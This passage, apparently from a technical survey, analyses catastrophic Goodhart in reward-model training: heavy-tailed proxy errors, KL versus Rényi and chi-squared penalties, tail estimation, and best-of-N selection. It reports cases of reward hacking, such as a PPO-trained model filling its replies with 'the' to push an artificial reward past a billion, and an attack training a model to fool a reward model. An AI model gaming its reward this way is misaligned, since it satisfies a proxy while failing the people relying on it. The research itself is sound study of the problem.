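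The last column shows the effect of ranking. The favoured responses have a quantile reward of almost 1 and the average is one half, so moving a probability of 0.001 to them adds at most 0.0005. A policy that shifts probability slightly towards better responses across the whole range gains about 0.042 for the same divergence of 0.0105 nats, more than 80 times as much.

#### From scores to language models

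The construction changes a distribution of scores, but a language model assigns probabilities to texts. Kwa and colleagues apply the construction to texts by multiplying the probability of every text that scores above the threshold by one factor and the probability of every text below it by another. Texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the original and changed distributions is the same for texts as for scores. Any distribution over texts can be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so a language model can represent it.

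A real model can produce only finitely many texts, so no reward has a heavy tail that continues indefinitely. Raising a single text's probability from q under the reference model to a much larger value α adds about α·log(α/q) nats of KL divergence. This increases the KL-penalized reward if the text's score exceeds the average by more than β·log(α/q). At β = 1, a text with q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ must therefore score about 223 points above the average to justify raising its probability to one in a thousand. Whether actual reward models give such texts such high scores is an empirical question.

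#### What happens to the true reward

This is a problem only if the extreme scores do not reflect extreme quality. Suppose the proxy reward U is the sum of the true reward V and an error X. If V is light-tailed and X makes U heavy-tailed, the policies in the table obtain ever higher proxy rewards at ever smaller divergences. A small divergence cannot change the average of a light-tailed variable much, so the true reward approaches the reference model's level. This result requires no assumption about how X and V are related.

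If V is standard normal and X is an independent Pareto error, the first policy in the table gains about 20 points of proxy reward but only about 0.0000002 points of true reward. A proxy score above 10,000 is almost certainly due to a large error, so it provides almost no information about the response's quality.

Kwa and colleagues show that the KL divergence does not cause this. They consider a system that draws from the reference model until a response scores above a threshold t, and prove a second pair of theorems for when the true reward V and the error X are independent. If X has a well-behaved heavy tail and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to the reference average as t rises. If the tail of X falls faster than every exponential and V has no upper limit, that average grows without limit. For example, when V and X are both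 standard normal, the average is about 5 at a threshold of 10 and about 50 at a threshold of 100. When X is Pareto instead, the average is only 0.2 at a threshold of 10 and about 0.02 at a threshold of 100.

These theorems show that bad policies with a high objective exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that the low-divergence policies are one family among many with a high objective, and that in an actual run the reward and the divergence may both grow, and possibly the true reward too. An algorithm that learns only from its own samples would also have to sample the extreme responses. A response with probability 10⁻⁸ under the reference model has a 1% chance of appearing in a million draws from that model.

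### When are light-tailed errors harmless?

Optimising the proxy improves the true reward if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward V is also unbounded above, its average under the optimal policy goes to infinity as β falls to zero. They state the independence assumption in their discussion but omit it from the formal theorem, which requires it.

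Independence makes the result easy to see. The optimal policy weights each response by

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β).

If V and X are independent among the reference model's responses, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the true reward is distributed as if the policy had been trained on V alone with the same β. But the error X adds to the policy's divergence from the reference model, so the policy gains less true reward at a given divergence. If V and X are normal with variance 1, a policy with a divergence of 2 gains 1.4 points of true reward, compared with 2 points under a perfect reward model.

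The limit also requires Z to be finite for every β, which is a stronger condition than light tails. For example, if the error is independent and exponential with mean 1, no optimum exists for β of 1 or below, so an optimal policy can never raise the mean of a standard normal V by more than 1 point.

#### Errors that depend on quality

An error that has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward can still stop the true reward from growing. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 for ordinary responses, those with V between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses with large positive errors. At the penalised optimum, the error multiplies the weight of ordinary responses by exp(2/β²), while the entire tail of V can contribute only exp(1/(2β²)).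 The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0, but it is 1, because the ordinary responses with V close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given proxy score. With either limit, the true reward stops growing while the proxy reward does not.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that strongly optimising small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. This should not happen if the errors in those models are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, because texts with large errors have features that people dislike. They mention heavy-tailed errors in those reward models as another possibility.

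Mroueh derives the same rise and fall from overestimation. Suppose that the proxy's overestimation of the true reward, suitably averaged over the responses of the policy that is optimal for the true reward, is at least δ times that policy's divergence. The true gain of the policy trained on the proxy is then at most

√(2s²·KL) − δ·KL,

where the first divergence belongs to the policy trained on the proxy and the second to the one that is optimal for the true reward. If the two divergences are about equal and s = 1 and δ = 0.5, this ceiling peaks at a divergence of 2 and reaches zero at 8. The scores are sub-Gaussian throughout, so a light tail does not by itself protect the true reward.

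A smaller β amplifies the effect of each error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues express the loss from training on the proxy through exp(X/β). If the proxy overrates one response by 1 point relative to another, the odds of the policy choosing it over the other are exp(1/β) times what they should be. They also prove that averaging n reward models brings the resulting policy's true reward closer to the best attainable value, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. The proof requires bounded rewards and errors that average out across models. Without the bound, averaging may not be enough. If five independent Pareto errors each exceed a high threshold t with probability 1/t², their average exceeds t with probability of about 0.2/t², which is still a heavy tail.

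### Bounding each reward or bounding the average

A bounded transformation prevents catastrophic Goodhart only if it acts on each response's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues contrast this with an objective that applies a bounded function to the average,

h(E_π[r]) − β·KL.

The second design fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. A policy can then make E_π[r] arbitrarily large with almost no divergence from the reference model, which brings h(E_π[r]) arbitrarily close to its upper limit. Any larger divergence only lowers the objective, so every near-optimal policy stays extremely close to the reference model, and the true reward hardly improves if it is light-tailed.

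With h(r) = r/(1 + r), the first policy in the Pareto table gains much more if the developer averages the rewards before transforming them. If the developer applies h to the average reward, the result rises from h(2) = 0.67 to h(22) = 0.96, a gain of 0.29 at a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats. If the developer transforms each reward first, the average rises only from 0.6137 to 0.6141, because h stays below 1 and one response in a thousand can therefore contribute no more than 0.001.

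Capping the divergence does not help either. Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues point out that the true reward then has a finite limit, and they expect the policy to achieve little of it. Their informal argument considers a policy that can improve its ordinary responses, exploit errors more often, or exploit larger errors. Exploiting larger errors requires by far the least divergence for a given gain in reward. In the Pareto case, a policy that produces extreme responses one time in a thousand can multiply the average score of those responses by ten for an extra 0.0046 nats. That raises the policy's average reward by 180 points the first time and 1,800 the second. With a normally distributed true reward and a divergence of 2 nats, the same increase in divergence would add about 0.002 points.

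Another remedy, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, is to keep the raw reward but replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily.

### Order-preserving maps cannot correct a wrong order

Bounding each reward limits how much a policy gains from a rare outlier, but a strictly increasing function h leaves a bad response above any good one that the proxy ranks below it. Relative to the reference model, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad response against the good one by

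exp((h(r_bad) − h(r_good))/β),

which exceeds 1 for every such h. *GARDO* (2025), on models that generate images, makes the same point for the raw reward: if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and the proxy ranks them wrongly, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often. A transformation can shrink the factor, but never below 1.

Suppose that the 5% of reference responses with the highest proxy scores are in fact bad. With the quantile reward, the optimal policy's share of these responses is

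(1 − exp(−0.05/β))/(1 − exp(−1/β)).

At β = 0.1 this is 39%, and best-of-10 is no better at 40%. To see the effect on quality, suppose the true reward is 0 for the bad responses and equals the quantile for the other 95%.

| β | KL divergence | Average quantile reward | Share of bad responses | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 8% | 0.51 |
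| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 22% | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 39% | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.01 |

The true reward rises at first, because training also favours the good responses just below the top. It peaks near β = 0.2 and then collapses, while the quantile reward keeps improving. Every reward in this example lies between 0 and 1.

The quantile reward helps when bad responses are rare. With its 10-fold cap at β = 0.1, bad responses that make up one in a million of the reference model's outputs can make up at most about one in 100,000 of the policy's. It protects against isolated extreme errors far better than against a common mistake that affects the whole top of the ranking. Correcting the common mistake would require a function that decreases over part of the range, and a developer could choose that function only after finding out which high-scoring responses are bad.

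The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true order of preference. This definition fits the failure described here, but it is too narrow for training with a KL penalty, where a reward that orders responses correctly but spaces their scores wrongly can also favour the wrong policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad response can slow training even if it isn't ranked first, as long as its proxy score is above the policy's starting average. The policy may drift towards the bad response and stall there before it finds anything better. An order-preserving map would still place the bad response above many better ones, although changing the gaps between scores may change how long the policy stalls.

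## Are the scores of real reward models heavy-tailed?

A reward that is heavy-tailed under the reference model allows catastrophic Goodhart. On ordinary model-written text, the reward models discussed below look light-tailed over the range that samples cover, but a deliberate attack on one of them produced a heavier upper tail. Measuring scores does not show how the errors in them are distributed or how much people value the best responses.

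### Quantile plots and the Hill estimator

A quantile plot compares a sample with a chosen distribution by plotting each score against the value that a score of the same rank would have under that distribution. A good fit gives a straight line. The exponential distribution is a natural choice because a heavy tail falls more slowly than every exponential. On an exponential plot, the score that a fraction p of responses exceed appears at horizontal position x = log(1/p). Normal scores rise roughly as √(2x), so their curve flattens. Weibull scores with P(R > t) = exp(−√t) rise as x², and Pareto scores with P(R > t) = 1/t² rise as e^(x/2), so both curves keep getting steeper.

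The Hill estimator measures how slowly a power-law tail falls. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest and a cut-off K, it is

H = (1/K)·Σᵢ log(r₍ᵢ₎/r₍K+1₎), summed over the K highest scores.

If P(R > t) is proportional to t^(−a) above the cut-off, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. H therefore estimates 1/a, with a standard error of about H/√K. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) note in *Best-of-Tails* that a small K makes the estimate noisy, while a large K includes ordinary scores that do not follow the power law.

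Researchers usually plot H for many cut-offs and check whether it settles at a positive value. The table gives the values that very large samples would produce.

| Distribution of R | Top 5% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Weibull, P(R > t) = exp(−√t) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Pareto, P(R > t) = 1/t² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

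The Weibull distribution is heavy-tailed, yet its Hill estimate falls towards zero, as the normal distribution's does, so a falling estimate is evidence against a power law but not against other kinds of heavy tail.

The estimate also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Adding 100 to every Pareto score lowers the estimate for the top 1% from 0.50 to 0.08, although the tail is as heavy as before.

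### How little a sample shows about the far tail

A kind of response that never appears in 16,000 draws could still have a probability as high as one in 5,000. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 16,000 is typically about four standard deviations above the mean. The optimal policy's average score is then above the highest sampled score whenever the penalty weight β is less than a quarter of the standard deviation.

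Even within that range, tail estimates are unreliable. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) examined scores from a toxicity classifier, not a reward model, but the statistical problem is the same. Zhou fitted a curve to the amounts by which scores exceed a threshold, a method that does not depend on the zero point. The fit gives a tail index, which is 1/a for a power law, 0 for the normal, exponential and Weibull distributions in the table, and negative for many tails that end at a maximum.

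In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test did not reveal the problem, because it accepted every curve in the pilot. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 requires at least 1,570 scores above the threshold in each group, or about 31,000 scores per group if the threshold marks the top 5%. By the same formula, an index near zero estimated from the 160 highest of 16,000 scores is uncertain by about 0.16 either way.

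The estimated index also depends on the scale of the scores. The classifier outputs a probability, and on that scale the estimates for the top 5% were between 0.9 and 1.2 for the four language models tested. An index of 1 or more implies an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that never exceeds 1. Zhou attributes these false heavy tails to the upper limit. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which keeps their order, the estimates for the top 1% were between −0.18 and 0.

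### Two reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two open reward models gave to random token sequences and to texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The reward models were Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Reward model | Texts scored | Normal plot | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens | close to normal | none reported |
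| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens | heavier than normal | exponential plot fits light or heavy tails; Hill estimate about 0.20 at high cut-offs but unstable at lower ones |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 Llama texts of up to 133 tokens | close to normal | exponential plot flattens; Hill estimate does not settle |

Only Starling's result on random tokens is ambiguous, because one outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. A Hill estimate of 0.20 would correspond to a power law with a = 5, but normally distributed scores centred on zero also give about 0.2 when the estimate uses the top 5% of scores. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic reference model than a random token generator.

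The Llama sample mixes many contexts because each text started from five random tokens, but the optimal policy for a prompt depends on the scores of responses to that prompt. If one context in a thousand had a heavy tail, only about 16 of the 16,000 scores would come from such contexts.

#### Searching for high-scoring text

Because sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, Kwa and colleagues also searched for them. Their method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, repeatedly replaces tokens in a sequence to raise its score. The best sequence scored 2.24 with Starling, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a divergence of

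0.01·(log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats.

The reported gain in average reward is only 0.026. The subtraction printed in the paper gives 0.019, probably because a minus sign is missing from Llama's average score. A policy that produced only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses would have the same divergence. Using the discovered sequence would improve the penalised objective only if β were below about 0.002.

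This search is therefore evidence against the enormous gains at small KL divergence that a heavy tail makes possible, but it optimized only for score and ignored probability. A sequence with the same score and a log-probability of −100 would add less than 1 nat of KL divergence at the same frequency. A search that optimized for both score and probability would test the danger more directly. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only part of the space of possible sequences and that stronger methods might find more extreme scores.

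### Newer reward models

Later measurements on ordinary text also suggest light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines scores from a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. A small Llama model generated the texts from questions in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In two selected cases and nine others, the top 20% of scores closely followed the tail of a normal distribution, although the rest of the distribution was skewed and had several peaks.

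The top 20% of a normal distribution starts only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so most of the fitted scores are just moderately high. A close fit to them provides little information about scores that occur once in a million responses.

Zhang and colleagues say that the scores of widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data, although they do not present a survey. The scores of their own small reward model, based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, also looked close to light-tailed, so they had to create heavy-tailed rewards to study training with them. For instance, they raised the absolute value of each score to the eighth power and kept its sign.

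They also used an attack called TOMPA to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to get high scores from the same Skywork reward model. The reward model received the tokens of each response without the prompt. In such attacks, even nonsensical text can score highly. With the usual KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became clearly heavier than that of a normal distribution.

"Heavier than normal" is a weaker finding than "heavy-tailed", since an exponential tail is heavier than normal but not heavy-tailed. Part of the evidence was that the sample average of exp(tR) grew faster with t than it would for a normal distribution. That average is finite for any sample, so it cannot show that the true mean is infinite. The scores also came from a policy trained to attack the reward model, while the theorems concern responses from the reference model. The experiment does show that a reward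 model with normal-looking scores on mathematics can have serious weaknesses elsewhere.

### Two meanings of "heavy-tailed"

Hsu and colleagues estimate a separate tail for each prompt, but what they measure is almost the reverse of what the Goodhart theorems describe. They first divide the scores by an upper limit R_max, so that no score exceeds 1. They then model the gap between a score and that maximum:

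P(1 − r ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ).

A large κ means that many responses score close to the maximum, which is what "heavy tail" means here. With κ = 10, about 63% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum. With κ = 0.1, the proportion is 10⁻²⁰. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, κ is 1. All these rewards are bounded, so catastrophic Goodhart in the theorems' sense cannot occur with any of them.

To estimate κ, Hsu and colleagues apply the Hill formula to 1/(1 − r), which turns scores near the maximum into large numbers. Their estimates vary widely across 500 prompts, each with 1,024 responses. For a sample of this size, their cut-off rule uses the 32 highest scores, which gives a standard error of about 18% of the estimate. They use the estimates to choose how strongly to favour high-scoring responses on each prompt. They warn that the estimates can be noisy with fewer than 50 responses and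 misleading when the score distribution has several peaks.

The choice of R_max also affects the result. Suppose the score just below the cut-off is 9 and one of the top scores is 9.5. This pair contributes log(1/0.5) = 0.69 to the average if R_max is 10, but only log(11/10.5) = 0.05 if R_max is 20. For a reward model without a known maximum, a prompt's tail can look heavy or light depending on the R_max that the developer chooses. The variation between prompts is useful for comparing them under a fixed R_max, but it is not evidence of rare, enormous scores.

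### Does a light-tailed score have light-tailed errors?

The measurements above are of the proxy score U = V + X, but the loss of true reward depends on its two parts, the true reward V and the error X. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed score as strong evidence that the error is light-tailed. They note that heavy tails in V and X could cancel out, but consider this unlikely.

The inference needs a condition on bad responses. Since X = U − V, an error above t requires either a score above t/2 or a true reward below −t/2. Hence

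P(X > t) ≤ P(U > t/2) + P(V < −t/2).

If both terms on the right shrink exponentially, large overestimates are rare. But if some responses are catastrophically harmful and the reward model gives them ordinary scores, the error can have a heavy upper tail while the score looks normal, so a quantile plot of U would not reveal the problem. A heavy-tailed score also need not contain heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent rewarded with its profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed.

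They simulated best-of-N selection to see how much the tail of the error matters. The true reward had a standard deviation of 2 and the error, in most cases, a standard deviation of 1. With normal errors, the true reward of the selected response kept rising up to N = 65,536. With heavy-tailed errors, drawn from Student t or lognormal distributions, it peaked at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases and then declined. This decline occurred even though the true reward accounted for most of the score's variation.

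In a second test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO on a reward that included an artificial heavy-tailed error, based on how often the word "the" appeared. The model eventually filled its responses with "the", and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. This shows that a model can learn to exploit a heavy-tailed error that is easy to reach, but not that ordinary reward models contain one.

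### What can comparisons show about human valuation?

The tail of the true reward is harder still to measure, because comparisons record which response people prefer and not by how much. Suppose one response wins all of 100 independent comparisons with another. If its true win probability is p, this happens with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is at least 5% only if p is at least 0.9705. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is therefore at least

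log(0.9705/0.0295) ≈ 3.5

with 95% confidence. The data set no upper limit. A gap of 10 would produce 100 straight wins 99.5% of the time, and a gap of 1,000 would do so almost every time. Even a million straight wins would raise the lower limit only to about 12.7.

Comparisons with intermediate responses can measure larger gaps, but even exact Bradley–Terry scores would not settle how heavy-tailed human valuation is. The model's win probability can be written in two equivalent ways:

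σ(r − r') = v/(v + v'), where v = e^r and v' = e^(r').

Suppose r has an exponential distribution with P(r > t) = exp(−2t) for t ≥ 0. Then v = exp(r) has a Pareto distribution with P(v > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1. People's valuations of responses are light-tailed if they are proportional to r and heavy-tailed if they are proportional to v. Both accounts give the same win probabilities for every comparison, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires information about amounts, such as how much people would pay for an improvement or how much harm a bad response causes.

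## Can a different penalty or selection rule handle heavy tails without changing the reward?

The KL penalty fails under heavy tails because it barely increases when an extremely rare response becomes merely rare. A developer who wants to keep the raw reward can choose a divergence that penalizes such shifts more. Related methods change how strongly scores affect the choice among sampled responses, or lower a response's score when the reward model's estimate is uncertain.

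### What different divergences charge

Let w be the factor by which a policy changes a response's probability, π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). The KL divergence is the average of log w over the policy's responses. The chi-squared divergence is an average over the reference model's responses:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[(w − 1)²].

The first policy in the earlier Pareto example raises the total probability of extreme responses from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³, so w is 100,000 for them. Its KL divergence is only about 0.01, because the logarithm of w is 11.5 and is weighted by 0.001. Its chi-squared divergence is about 100, because the square of w is 10¹⁰ and is weighted by 10⁻⁸.

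The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = log(E_ref[w^α])/(α − 1).

It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest w as α grows. It never decreases as α increases. The table gives these divergences for the policies that exploit the Pareto reward with P(R > t) = 1/t².

| Threshold for extreme scores | Gain in reward | KL | χ² | Rényi, α = 2 |
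|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 20 | 0.0105 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 10⁶ | 200 | 0.0017 | 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 10⁸ | 2,000 | 0.0002 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's gain is at most s·√χ², where s is the standard deviation of the reference model's scores. The gain minus a penalty of β·χ² is therefore at most s²/(4β). This bound holds whenever the variance is finite, so it applies to the heavy-tailed Weibull distribution with P(R > t) = exp(−√t), for which s is about 4.5.

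The Pareto distribution in the table has infinite variance, so it falls just outside the guarantee. At a fixed χ², a policy can gain without limit by spreading extra probability over an ever wider range of extreme scores, although the gain grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the highest score used. Limiting a Rényi divergence of order α above 2 bounds the gain for this distribution, because the corresponding inequality requires only that |r| raised to the power α/(α − 1) have a finite average. For α = 3, that power is 1.5.

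Rényi divergence works as a fixed limit but not as a penalty. A policy that returns only the reference responses scoring above t gives each of them w = 1/P(R > t), so its Rényi divergence of every order is log(1/P(R > t)). In the Weibull case this is √t, while the average reward exceeds t. An objective that subtracts β·D_α therefore has no maximum for any β and α. A limit on D_α rules out such policies once √t exceeds the limit. The chi-squared penalty also prevents the problem, because it grows as exp(√t).

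### The guarantee under a Rényi limit

Zhang and colleagues study the policy with the highest average raw reward among those whose Rényi divergence does not exceed a limit. Its factor w is proportional to

max(r − c, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

where c depends on the limit. Responses that score below c get zero probability. Above c, the weight grows linearly with the score for α = 2 and as a square root for α = 3, whereas KL gives exponential weights. If the limit is generous enough, the policy can produce only the highest-scoring responses. For responses with a total reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, that takes a limit of 46.

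Their guarantee assumes that the distance of a score from the reference average is sub-Weibull with index θ and scale K, meaning that the average of exp((|r − mean|/K)^θ) is at most 2. The gain of any policy is then at most

K·(2^(1/θ)·(D_α + A)^(1/θ) + 2),

where A depends only on α and θ. The bound is finite at every fixed divergence, even for θ below 1, so a Rényi limit prevents catastrophic Goodhart for sub-Weibull rewards.

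The bound is numerically loose. For θ = 1/2 and α = 2, the smallest A for which the proof works is about 9.1. The bound is then 335·K even for a policy identical to the reference model, whose gain is zero. For the Weibull reward and a policy with χ² = 100, it exceeds 3,000, while the Cauchy–Schwarz limit is 45. The new bound is tighter only at much larger divergences, because it grows as a power of D_α while the Cauchy–Schwarz limit grows exponentially.

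Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so its Rényi divergence of any order is at most log N. Under the guarantee, its reward can therefore grow no faster than order (log N)^(1/θ), which is the rate at which the largest of N Weibull scores grows. With θ = 1/2, squaring a large N multiplies this limit by about four.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that a KL limit cannot provide a similar guarantee. In it, a developer draws N responses, returns the best with probability 1/log N, and otherwise returns one at random. The table gives the results for the Weibull reward, whose reference average is 2.

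| N | How often the best is returned | Average reward | KL | Rényi, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 11% | 12 | at most 0.66 | 4.1 |
| 10⁸ | 5% | 22 | at most 0.79 | 11.9 |

The KL divergence stays below 1 for every N, while the average reward grows without limit.

### Training with the same ranking and a heavier tail

Zhang and colleagues also trained language models on a reward whose tail they had made heavier. They fine-tuned the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, on dialogues and then trained it with GRPO. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter model supplied the "gold" reward, which they used only for evaluation.

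They first put the proxy scores on a common scale, using the mean and spread of the reference model's scores. They then trained on

sign(r)·|r|^κ, with κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10.

This function is strictly increasing, so the ranking of responses is the same for every κ. With κ = 1, the scores do not change. With κ = 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, a score of 2 becomes 256, and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. If the original scores are sub-Gaussian, the transformed scores are sub-Weibull with θ = 2/κ.

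Every run used β = 1, and the penalty was either KL or a Rényi divergence of order 2 to 10. Training lasted up to 1,500 steps, with an evaluation on 128 held-out prompts every ten steps.

With the KL penalty and κ of 6 or more, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference model, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell sharply. With every Rényi penalty, the gold reward rose and then levelled off, and higher proxy rewards still went with higher gold rewards. The decline under KL became clear only for larger values of κ. The ranking was the same for every κ, so ranking errors alone cannot explain this pattern, and the spacing of the scores must have mattered.

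The experiments give weaker evidence for the choice of divergence. A Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so at β = 1 the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. Raising β in the KL runs might have prevented the decline too, but the experiments kept β fixed. They also subtracted the Rényi divergence from the reward, while the theorem concerns a fixed limit on the divergence.

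GRPO's usual standardisation limits every advantage in a group of four responses, the number Zhang and colleagues drew per prompt, to 1.73. This limit complicates their suggestion that occasional extreme rewards dominated the updates. If the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the standardised advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the scores are first raised to the eighth power, the advantages become −0.61, −0.61, −0.52 and 1.73. The highest-scoring response gets a slightly larger advantage, and the second-best response is discouraged instead of encouraged. With the usual standardisation, the power map would therefore have changed training mainly by focusing it on one response in each group.

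A Rényi penalty is also hard to estimate from samples. In the example where extreme responses have a probability of 0.001 under the policy, a sample of 100 responses contains none of them 90% of the time. The estimated chi-squared and Rényi divergences are then close to zero, although the true chi-squared divergence is 100.

#### Random noise and an attack

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues added zero-mean Weibull noise to the proxy reward. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward again rose and levelled off. The settings they list for this test do not include a KL penalty, so the test does not show that KL would have done worse. If the noise is drawn anew each time a response is scored, each response's expected reward is unchanged and the policy has no lasting error to exploit. In that case, the test measures how noisy updates affect training.

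In the third test, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on the Skywork reward model with different penalties. With the KL penalty, the attacked model's scores kept rising, while those of an independent reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both sets of scores rose and gradually levelled off, and the upper tail of the attacked model's scores was lighter, especially at order 4. The attack is a more realistic source of extreme scores than a power map, but β was again 1 for every penalty.

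### Linear weights at inference time

The chi-squared penalty also leads to a rule for choosing among sampled responses, which needs no training of the policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) develop it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* and call it inference-time pessimism. They subtract (β/2)·χ² from the average proxy reward. The best policy then has

w = max((r − λ)/β, 0),

where λ makes the average of w over the reference model's responses equal to 1. The weight is linear in the reward. In the earlier example of a single response that scores 100 and has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, the optimal policy under KL with β = 2 nearly always produces that response. With the chi-squared penalty, the response becomes only 51 times as likely as before.

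The method works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which their weights average 1.
3. Go through responses from the reference model, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, sampling under the chi-squared rule takes on the order of R_max/β draws, up to a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL optimum in the same way can take exp(R_max/β) draws. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the largest weight is at most 11 under the chi-squared rule but can reach about 22,000 under KL.

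#### Why the rule limits the effect of errors

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy over the reference model's responses. Let C be the average of w² for a good policy π*, which is a measure of how well the reference model covers its responses. A smaller C means better coverage. A short calculation shows that the exact chi-squared optimum falls short of π* in true reward by at most

ε·√C + β·C/2 + ε²/(2β).

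The first term allows for the proxy underrating π*, and the second is the penalty π* would incur. The last term covers overrated responses in the chosen policy. If the average of w² for that policy is c, errors can inflate its score by at most ε·√c, but its penalty grows as β·c/2. The difference between ε·√c and β·c/2 is never more than ε²/(2β).

With β = ε/√C, the total is 2ε·√C, or 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that no method limited to sampling and scoring responses can guarantee a shortfall below about a quarter of ε·√C. Best-of-N can do worse, with a worst-case shortfall of order ε^(2/3) even at the ideal N. A small N may miss the best responses, but the average of its w² can be close to N/2, so the shortfall that errors can cause grows as ε·√N.

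Huang and colleagues assume that both the true and the proxy reward lie between 0 and R_max. The calculation for the exact optimum needs only a finite variance and a finite mean-square error. The upper limit matters for sampling, because if scores can be huge, the sampler must accept ordinary responses very rarely. The coverage requirement is harder to avoid. If the only good answers have a total reference probability of one in a million, C is at least a million, and the guarantee is useful only if ε is far below 0.001.

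#### Results on mathematics and science questions

The experiments used questions with checkable answers from GSM8K (school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and MATH (competition problems). With one weak reward model on GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy under the pessimistic rule rose and levelled off. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, under four reward models.

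| Task | Rule | OpenAssistant | Gemma | Llama | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K | Best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU | Pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU | Best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH | Pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH | Best-of-8,192 | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

The reported uncertainty is about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other tasks, so the only clear difference is for the OpenAssistant reward model on GSM8K. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β but kept N at 8,192. Best-of-N might have done better with a smaller N for the weaker reward models.

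They suspect that right-or-wrong tasks hide the advantage of their method. If a tenth of the reference answers are correct, the best policy makes each correct answer 10 times as likely. Under that policy, the average w equals the largest w, and when the two are equal, best-of-N with a suitable N is already close to optimal.

### Moving between exponential and linear weights

Linear weights protect against errors in the highest scores, but they may also waste good responses when the reward model is accurate. The Best-of-Tails method of Hsu and colleagues therefore chooses a different rule for each prompt. It weights each sampled response by

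(1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

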